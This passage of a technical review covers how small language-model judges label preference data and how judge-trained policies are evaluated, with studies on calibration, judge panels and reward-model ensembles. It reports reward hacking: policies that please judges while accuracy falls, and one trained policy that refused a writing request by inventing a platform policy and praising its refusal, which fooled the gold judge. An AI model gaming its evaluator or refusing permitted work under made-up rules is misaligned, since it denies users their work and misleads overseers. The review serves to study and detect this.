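Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They used an existing DPO-trained model to compute the implicit reward gap for each labelled pair and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. The gap is negative when the model disagrees with the label, so the kept pairs include many that Gao, Li and colleagues would drop. Qi and colleagues argue that a model learns most from pairs with small gaps because they produce the strongest gradients.

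With an 8B policy on UltraFeedback, DPO on the hard 10% of pairs reached a length-adjusted win rate of 18.4%, judged by GPT-4o, compared with 17.5% for a random 10%. On three other datasets, the hard pairs beat a random selection by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Training on the full UltraFeedback set also gave 18.4%, so adding the other 90% of the data did not raise the win rate, which may be the more surprising result.

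The two papers used different policies and measured difficulty with different models, so it's hard to say why they disagree. But the labels in Qi and colleagues' datasets came from people or automated scoring systems, not from the model that measured difficulty. When a small judge both labels the pairs and measures the gaps, its labels on the closest pairs are nearly random, so strong gradients from those pairs are of little use.

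A developer may still want to keep some doubtful pairs. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) notes that middling confidence can mean both responses are good. It reports that datasets with an even spread of confidence produced better policies than the original datasets, where most labels were confident. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) favour pairs where an external score shows a clear difference that the policy's implicit rewards don't yet reflect. This avoids both near-ties and pairs the policy has already learned.

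### Confident mistakes

All of these methods assume that a judge makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low. If the mistakes are random, confidence doesn't help identify them. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested this by adding errors to labels. When the errors were concentrated on close pairs, filtering at a confidence of 0.8 improved the policy even though it removed more than half the data. When labels were reversed at random, the share of wrong labels was the same at every threshold, so filtering didn't help. A threshold of 0.99 made the policy worse in every case, because too few pairs remained.

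A systematic bias is worse, because the judge can be most confident where the bias is strongest. Suppose a judge adds 0.015 points for each extra token, and the shorter response is truly better by 1 point in each of these three pairs.

| Extra tokens in the longer response | Judge's verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Shorter, by 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 100 | Longer, by 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 300 | Longer, by 3.5 | 0.94 |

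The worst mistake gets nearly three times the weight of the correct label. Filtering would probably keep that mistake and drop the correct label.

Weighting limited the damage in the tampering experiment by Afzali and colleagues, where the judge learned from mislabelled harmful responses. The policy's harmlessness score fell by 4.2 points with weighting and 7.9 without it. Conflicting examples may have left the judge less confident about harmful responses. Weighting didn't help in the online experiment, where the judge had to label the policy's new responses, which were unfamiliar to it. Weighted labels did about as badly as unweighted ones, scoring 55.1% on HH-RLHF and 46.2% on TL;DR.

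### Checking a judge's confidence

A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its probability is 0.7. Afzali and colleagues describe their weight as well calibrated, but they report no test of this, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt it. In response to a prompt from someone who wants to get away with not paying taxes, the judge prefers "You can download it from your browser" to another answer that is no more relevant, and gives that preference a weight of 0.9999.

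*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that calibration matters especially for a judge weaker than the system it oversees, because such a judge has to flag the cases where it needs help. Training on the target labels with a suitable loss, such as the one used for reward models, should produce calibrated probabilities. A prompted language model has not had this training, and even a trained judge can become overconfident after too many passes over a small dataset.

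A developer can check calibration with human-labelled pairs that the judge hasn't trained on:

1. Record the judge's probability for the response it prefers in each pair.
2. Sort the pairs into bands, such as 0.5–0.6, 0.6–0.7 and so on up to 1.
3. In each band, compare the average probability with the share of pairs on which people agree with the judge.

With 100 pairs in a band, the measured share has a standard error of about 4 or 5 percentage points, so about 1,000 pairs are enough for a rough check.

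*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a check of this kind on 490 pairs, comparing the judge's token probabilities with those it states when asked. Here the bands cover the probability that response A wins, so they run from 0 to 1.

| Band | Stated: average | Stated: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
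| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

When the token probabilities averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time. In the middle bands, a higher token probability did not correspond to a higher chance of winning. Stated probabilities were more accurate, with an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. A very small judge may not be able to state a sensible probability, so it would need the same check.

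Noisy human labels can make a good judge look overconfident. If annotators are right 75% of the time, as the earlier rough estimate for HH-RLHF suggests, a judge that is right on 95% of the pairs in a confidence band will match only about 73% of the human labels. Having several people label each pair in the test set reduces this problem.

If the judge is simply too confident, the usual fix is to divide every score gap by a constant chosen on the held-out pairs. For example, if the judge is right on only 73% of pairs with a gap of 3, dividing by 3 lowers their weight from 0.91 to 0.46. Dividing by a constant changes the weights and soft labels but not the order of the pairs, so it doesn't affect a filter that keeps the top 30%.

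Dividing by a constant can't fix a bias toward length. The developer can detect this bias by repeating the check separately for pairs where the judge chose the longer response and pairs where it chose the shorter one. If the judge is right 60% of the time in the first group and 85% in the second at the same stated confidence, each group needs its own correction. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) makes the general point that a developer can use held-out labels to correct a weak judge's stable bias, or even reverse its verdicts.

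### Sending doubtful pairs to someone else

A developer can pay for a better label instead of down-weighting a doubtful one. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the judge abstain. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities and computes the entropy, which is highest when the average is 0.5. It then uses held-out labels to set the entropy cutoff for accepting a verdict. With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted verdicts, the measured rate was 9.7–9.9%. The guarantee on the error rate holds only if new pairs resemble the held-out ones, so it could fail as the policy's responses change during training.

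*Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a judge's confidence to decide whether to accept its verdict or consult another model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea during reinforcement learning. A fast reward model scores most pairs and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger, slower judge. Choosing pairs by uncertainty worked significantly better on reward model benchmarks than consulting the strong judge at random at the same cost, and it also improved the trained policies.

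At Lambert's prices, sending pairs to people costs at least a hundred times as much as sending them to a frontier model. Much of that money would be spent on close pairs, where people disagree most and correcting a label improves the policy little.

Human effort seems better spent on labels that are probably wrong than on labels that are only uncertain. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels helps find the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. People correct these, and the process repeats. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reuses human labels by retrieving similar human-labelled pairs as examples for the language models that label the rest.

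Neither approach is certain to catch a bias that the judge and the reward model share, since the reward model would agree with the biased labels. It is therefore worth having people label a random sample of the confident pairs too. The same sample can serve as the held-out set for checking calibration.

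## Combining several small judges

A developer can also have several small judges label each pair and keep the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

PaLM 2 Extra-Small's labels on summaries matched human preferences 62.7% of the time. A majority vote of five judges with that accuracy would match about 73% of the time if their errors were independent, which is close to the 73.8% that the larger PaLM 2 Small reached alone.

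Real judges share errors, though. Five copies of Extra-Small would give identical verdicts and stay at 62.7%. If three 70% judges give one shared verdict on half the pairs and err independently on the rest, the panel is right on 74.2% of pairs. The shared verdicts remove half the gain from voting.

Voting can also make a bias worse. If each judge has a 60% chance of preferring a response that is longer but worse, a majority of three independent judges prefers it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine prefers it 73% of the time.

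### Juries of small models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for panels. Its panel had three members from different developers: Command R (35 billion parameters), Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On factual questions, each member checked a model's answer against a reference answer, and the panel took the most common verdict. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, the members scored responses from 1 to 5, and the panel averaged the scores.

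The first three rows of the table show agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa). The last row shows how well each judge's ranking of chatbots correlated with the ranking from Arena's users.

| Test | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

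The panel beat GPT-4 on every test, at less than a seventh of the price. But on the factual questions it barely differed from its best member, so most of its lead came from members that were individually better than GPT-4 at this task. The lead was also partly due to GPT-4's prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

The panel did have one clear advantage over a single judge. On multi-step HotpotQA questions, the accuracy scores it gave different models deviated less from the human scores, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Verga and colleagues used the panel only to evaluate finished models, and didn't train a policy on its verdicts.

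### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, $k$ judges are equivalent to $k$ independent votes. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise the total above 2.5.

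*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine large models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 items from each of three datasets, most of them about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and 67.5% for the average member. If the members had erred independently, the panel would have reached about 94%.

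On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The result was similar on preference pairs from RewardBench, where nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. Adding many more judges doesn't help much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 votes on the same three kinds of task.

A panel with a low count can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy. The three judges that share half their verdicts are worth 1.5 votes by this formula, but their panel is still 4 points better than any one of them.

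### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

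The last finding is somewhat encouraging for small judges, which are usually less accurate and may therefore err more independently. But it doesn't apply directly to preference labels, because each pair has only one wrong verdict, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. The benefit of a panel depends on how often its members are wrong about the same pairs.

Agreement within a panel can also be mistaken for accuracy. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people judged answers in several Indian languages. When choosing the better of two medical answers, the models agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.445) but very little with people (0.128).

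In a second dataset, three people rated each answer, which allows a comparison with how well people agree. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The judges came close to human agreement on task quality, the only criterion with requirements that a rater could check. On the other two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their shared opinion differed from people's. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ensembles moved toward the judges' opinion rather than the human one.

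A small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), found the same pattern. Three judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did about how comprehensive an analysis was (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus. But when annotators agree that little, their consensus is too noisy for even a good judge to correlate strongly with it.

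### Ensembles of reward models

A panel's errors matter more in training than in evaluation, because training pushes the policy toward responses the panel overrates. The clearest tests of panels in training use *reward-model ensembles*, in which several reward models score each response and a formula combines the scores.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three formulas for combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

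$$\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\mathrm{var}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2$$

The mean weights all members equally. The minimum takes the lowest score, so a response scores high only if every member scores it high. The third formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The table applies the formulas to three invented responses, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

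| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Bad answer that all members overrate | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean wrongly ranks the second response above the first, while the other two formulas rank them correctly. All three formulas rank the third response highest, because the scores contain no sign of an error that every member makes.

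The formulas also need scores with a common zero point. Bradley–Terry training doesn't set one, so one member's scores may be arbitrarily 2 points lower than another's, and the minimum would then nearly always come from that member. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

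### What ensembles gained in training

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A 7B gold model labelled pairs of responses, and in most experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each reward model in the main experiments had 44 million, about 30 times fewer.

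They first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward still fell eventually when they averaged the ensemble's scores, but not when they used the lowest score or penalized variance among the scores.

In reinforcement learning with PPO, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced the late decline in gold reward, but preventing the decline also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which limited the policy's improvement. Ensembles still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Four or five reward models were usually enough.

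These results come from favourable conditions, because the gold model both labelled the training pairs and scored the policies. If its scores favoured long answers, the ensemble would have learned the same bias, and that bias would have raised the policies' final scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels instead, and tested whether ensembles work better when their members differ more. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. At each size, the reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

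Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately. Summaries chosen by a single 3B reward model beat the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model, and to 90% for an ensemble with separately pretrained members. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may inflate all three figures. The method of combining scores made little difference, and taking the mean was usually the best or close to it.

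Separately pretrained ensembles also held up better in reinforcement learning, but several kinds of reward hacking survived:

- Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the human data were lists.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

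Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a penalty for disagreement couldn't prevent them. In the human data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but training greatly amplified this preference.

Some ensembles use less compute by training several small output layers on one shared model. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a 1.3B reward model with three such layers did about as well in PPO as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles, whose members each add a small set of weights to the shared model, were less prone to reward hacking than ensembles that differ only in their output layer. In both designs, the members share one pretrained model, so they lack the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

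### Choosing the members

When combining judges, using different model families usually helps more than using different prompts. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula above, three judges from one family are worth 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families are worth 1.8.

Sampling several verdicts from one judge adds even less variety. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared a majority vote over five samples with a probe on the judge's activations. On the two tests where length predicted the right label, the probe was at least 17 points more accurate, so repeated sampling did not correct the judges' length bias.

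Picking the most accurate individual models is a reasonable start, but it tends to select models that make the same errors. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges. On all four of their datasets, some panels were both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing one or two members of that panel raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. When they chose replacements for variety instead, judges ranked 15th to 32nd in individual accuracy replaced judges from the top six. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, though, so luck probably accounts for some of the gain.

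Three to five judges seem to be enough. In Kohli's panel, five judges supplied 90% of the effective votes of all nine. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that returns diminished at about three judges. An odd number also avoids ties when every judge must pick one of two responses.

### Votes, averages and weights

A majority vote doesn't account for each judge's confidence. If three judges give response A probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, A wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is 0.40, so averaging picks B. Averaging works better if the judges' probabilities are calibrated. If they aren't, one overconfident judge can outweigh the rest, and a vote is safer.

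The share of votes can also serve as a rough soft label. Li and colleagues compared the vote shares of 32 judges with the labels of 100 people. The judges' shares matched the human shares about as closely as those of two to four randomly chosen people would.

The next choice is whether some members should count for more. If errors are independent, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability $p$ is

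$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose one judge is right on 80% of pairs and two others are each right on 65%. The weights are 1.39, 0.62 and 0.62, so the two weaker judges cannot outvote the strong one, and the weighted panel is right 80% of the time. An equal vote would be right only 78.7% of the time. If the weaker judges were each right on 70% of pairs, their combined weight would exceed the strong judge's, and an equal vote would be right 82.6% of the time.

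The developer has to estimate these accuracies from human labels. With 200 labelled pairs, each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences in weight mean little. The formula also counts shared errors more than once. Kohli tested accuracy weighting and a classic method that estimates each annotator's error rates. Neither recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers.

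A few hundred human labels may help more when used to improve one judge than to combine several. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled pairs from LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is often worse, and trained a 1.5B policy on them with DPO. The policy ranked 46.3% of held-out pairs correctly after training on a 7B judge's own verdicts, 78.7% with labels from a probe on the same judge, and 82.5% with the correct labels. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels helped by at most 2.5 points.

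### When the judges split

A developer can also keep only the pairs on which every judge agrees. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database queries, which the panel accepts only if every judge approves. For preference labels, the rule is the same as keeping a pair only if the smallest of the judges' preference margins is positive.

If three independent judges are each right on 70% of pairs, all three agree on 37% of pairs and are right on 93% of those. If they instead share a single verdict on half the pairs and judge the rest independently, they agree on 69% of pairs but are right on only 76% of those. Frequent agreement may therefore mean that some of the judges are redundant.

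In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 91% of those. On the rest, the majority was right about 63% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign of a good label, though a much weaker one than it would be if the nine judges were independent.

Pairs on which the judges disagree still have some value. The developer can give them less weight, or send the closest splits to a larger judge. Dropping them all would have removed two-thirds of Kohli's items, and the unanimous labels that remained could still be wrong where the judges share a bias.

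### One larger judge for the same money

The computation needed to read a token is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, so three 4B judges together need slightly less than one 14B judge. The table uses Galatolo and Beloucif's results for prompted judges to roughly compare Qwen 3 14B with a majority vote of Gemma 3 4B and two other judges, assuming that the developer can find two that are equally accurate.

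| Dataset | One 4B judge | Three, sharing half their verdicts | Three, independent | One 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 85.0% | 89.5% | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.4% | 66.5% | 69.6% | 71.2% |

The panel beats the larger judge on Nectar only if its members share less than about half their verdicts, and it loses on UltraFeedback even if its members are independent. Assuming that all members are equally good also favors the panel, since Llama 3.2 3B scored only 66.7% and 54.4% on the two datasets.

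The savings over a frontier model have also become less important. At the April 2024 prices in Verga and colleagues' paper, their panel cost \$1.25 per million input tokens and \$4.25 per million output tokens, compared with \$10 and \$30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Labelling 100,000 pairs in both orders, with 1,000 tokens in and 100 out each time, would have cost about \$335 with the panel and \$2,600 with GPT-4 Turbo. At Lambert's 2026 prices, a frontier model can label the same pairs for less than \$1,000, so a panel saves little unless the judges have to run throughout training.

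A developer who has several small judges can compare the panel with its best member on held-out human labels. If the panel and that member disagree on 20% of pairs, the measured difference in their accuracy on 500 pairs has a standard error of about 2 points. Unless the panel's lead is clearly larger than that, the best member alone may be just as good, and it uses less compute.

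## Testing whether the policy improved or only learned to please the judge

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts usually scores higher with that judge afterwards, whether or not its responses have improved. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, could measure both the judge's scores and actual improvement because the task was grade-school maths, where every answer was either right or wrong. The judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and GRPO rewarded the policy for solutions that the judge marked correct. The table shows results for two Qwen 2.5 policies on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

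| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | – | 61% → 46.5% |

The last judge, which was smaller than its policy, accepted 99% of the policy's wrong answers late in training, up from 55% at the start. The 1.5B judge accepted the same policy's wrong answers about as readily, so Wang saw no sign that being smaller than the policy made the problem worse.

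The wrong answers often look sound. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Most preference training uses responses that have no answer key, so the developer needs other ways to detect whether the policy has only learned to please the judge. Some of these require preparation before training starts.

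### Human labels to set aside

Before training, the developer should hold out several hundred human-labelled pairs. It's best to split the data by prompt, so that neither the judge nor the policy trains on any prompt in the held-out set. The developer can then use these labels to measure the accuracy of the training judge and of any other model that might evaluate the finished policy.

Old pairs can't cover behaviour that appears only during training, so people also need to label some of the policy's later responses. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses for harm without knowing the model, the training step or the evaluation judge's score. On average, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.831 with the mean of two researchers' ratings, while the third researcher's ratings correlated at 0.822. The judge seemed to rate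 some kinds of response as less harmful than the researchers did, so the researchers relied on its scores to track changes in harm during training, not to measure absolute levels.

### Three policies to compare with

A win rate means little without knowing what else could have produced it. The developer should therefore compare the policy with three others:

- an SFT-only policy, which has had no preference training
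- a shuffled-label policy, trained on the same pairs with winners picked at random
- a human-label policy, trained on the same pairs with labels from people

All the policies being compared should start from the same SFT model and use the same training settings. Otherwise a policy can look better just because it started from a worse model, which may have happened in Afzali and colleagues' experiments.

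| Judge-label policy beats SFT | It beats the shuffled-label policy | Human-label policy beats SFT | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The judge's labels helped |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | The gain doesn't depend on the labels |
| No | No | Yes | The judge's labels are poor |
| No | No | No | The pairs or training settings are poor, or the test is too small |

The last row shows a control in which Wang repeated the maths training with correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on 500 new problems, so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Without this control, one would have attributed the smaller policy's lack of progress to the judges too, even though perfect rewards did not clearly help it.

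Human labels cost more than judge labels, so a developer can save money by training the human-label policy on a subset of the pairs, as long as the judge-label policy it is compared with is trained on the same subset. At Lambert's prices, human labels for 5,000 pairs would cost at least \$5,000.

Each policy also needs more than one training run. Wang trained the 1.5B policy four times with a 3B judge. The average gain in accuracy did not exceed 3 points at any checkpoint, but one run gained 8.5 points.

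### How many comparisons

Suppose an evaluator compares two policies on $n$ prompts. If the policies are equally good, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. If one policy's true win rate is $p$, the test should detect the difference 80% of the time. The number of comparisons needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 gives 28, and squaring that gives about 780.

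| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 50 |

Tao and Li's 100 prompts could reliably reveal only a win rate of about 64% or more.

Each of the 780 comparisons needs its own prompt, because verdicts on the same prompt aren't independent. If 20% of comparisons are ties and the developer excludes them, the test needs about 980 prompts.

Evaluators also make mistakes. If one policy is better on 55% of prompts but the evaluator is right only 75% of the time, the measured win rate is 52.5%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 3,100 comparisons.

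A tie with the human-label policy needs the same care. If the judge-label policy wins exactly half of 780 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 46.5% to 53.5%, which rules out a large disadvantage but not a small one.

### Choosing the evaluator

People are the safest evaluators for open-ended responses if they see the responses in random order and don't know which policy produced each one. At a dollar each, 780 comparisons cost less than many training runs.

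Any model used for evaluation should come from a different developer than the training judge and should not have helped write the training data, since preference leakage could bias it towards the policy. A judge from another family is also more likely to notice what the training judge missed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges disagree 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge uses the scale.

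Direct comparisons are better than separate scores for this purpose. The same paper puts the noise at 0.41 to 1.24 points on several benchmarks that score responses from 0 to 5. The median improvement reported in other papers was 0.28 points, which is below the noise on every benchmark. This weakness seems to come from scoring responses one at a time rather than from using language models as judges.

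Even direct comparisons aren't fully repeatable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare two models' responses to 500 prompts, with identical instructions and the least random setting. The result changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts from one run to the next, but the overall score moved by only about 1 point because the changes mostly cancelled out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6% for single verdicts under a more random setting.

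One run may be enough to estimate a win rate, but identifying the prompts on which the policy got worse takes repeated runs. The overall score depends more on the evaluator's instructions than on which run is used. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, the score fell by 4.1 points. The evaluator's instructions should therefore stay the same for every policy.

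### What judged benchmarks have rewarded

By 2024, many papers on preference training relied mainly on benchmarks scored by a language model. Feuer and colleagues compared scores from one of these, Arena-Hard, with scores from 19 tests that have known answers. They measured how DPO on UltraFeedback changed the scores of three SFT models. The table shows the changes in points.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
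|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

Arena-Hard alone showed three clear improvements, but world knowledge fell each time, and the changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error.

Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores still had a correlation of 0.81 with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the response they prefer. Their correlations with two collections of tests with known answers were only 0.51 and 0.40. The benchmark may predict fairly well which response people will like, but much less well whether that response's claims are true.

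### A gold judge that was fooled

Newer evidence shows that a policy can also learn to game such a benchmark. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. The judges that answered immediately had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and those that reasoned first had 1.7 to 8 billion. The researchers then used each judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on everyday prompts with no checkable answers.

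Among judges that answered immediately, larger ones delayed reward hacking, and the gold judge's scores peaked higher. But even the 14B judge didn't prevent the hacking, and neither did a KL penalty.

Gold scores rose steadily with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the gains were not real progress. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, refused and said that platform policy forbade writing text. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a policy that banned what the user had asked for. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the response 9 out of 9.

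The policy used this strategy in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn about the strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard v2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6% of the time. The policy, an 8B model, therefore scored higher than Gemini 2.5, which got 85.2%. Testing with an unrelated judge is a useful precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher score means a better policy.

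The judges' agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses didn't predict how the policies trained with them would score. The 14B judge that answered immediately scored 87.8 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the policies trained with them ended up at opposite extremes of the gold judge's scale.

### Why a gold score can mislead

A gold score reveals only those flaws in the training judge that the gold model doesn't share. Suppose training improves a policy's true quality by 0.2. The policy also gains 1.0 on both scores by exploiting a shared flaw, such as a bias toward long answers, and 0.5 on the training judge's score alone by exploiting a flaw unique to that judge. The training judge's score rises by 1.7 and the gold score by 1.2. The scores differ by only 0.5, but they overstate the improvement by 1.5 and 1.0.

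The two models are likely to share flaws if they learned from the same preference labels or one learned from the other. The experiment with reasoning judges offers some evidence. The judges that produced the high gold scores had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges on the gold judge's scores alone, the gold score fell late in training, as it had with the judges that answered immediately. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning may have passed on its blind spots, which the policy could then exploit.

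Gold scores are more useful for rejecting a policy than for accepting one. If the gold score falls while the training judge's score rises, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a flaw that the judge and the gold model share. Gao and colleagues could treat their gold model as the truth because they were studying how the two scores diverge, not whether people would like the results.

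### Adjusting for length

The simplest check for length is to repeat the comparison using only prompts on which the two policies' responses have similar lengths. A regression makes use of all the prompts:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{win})}{P(\text{loss})} = a + b\,\Delta$$

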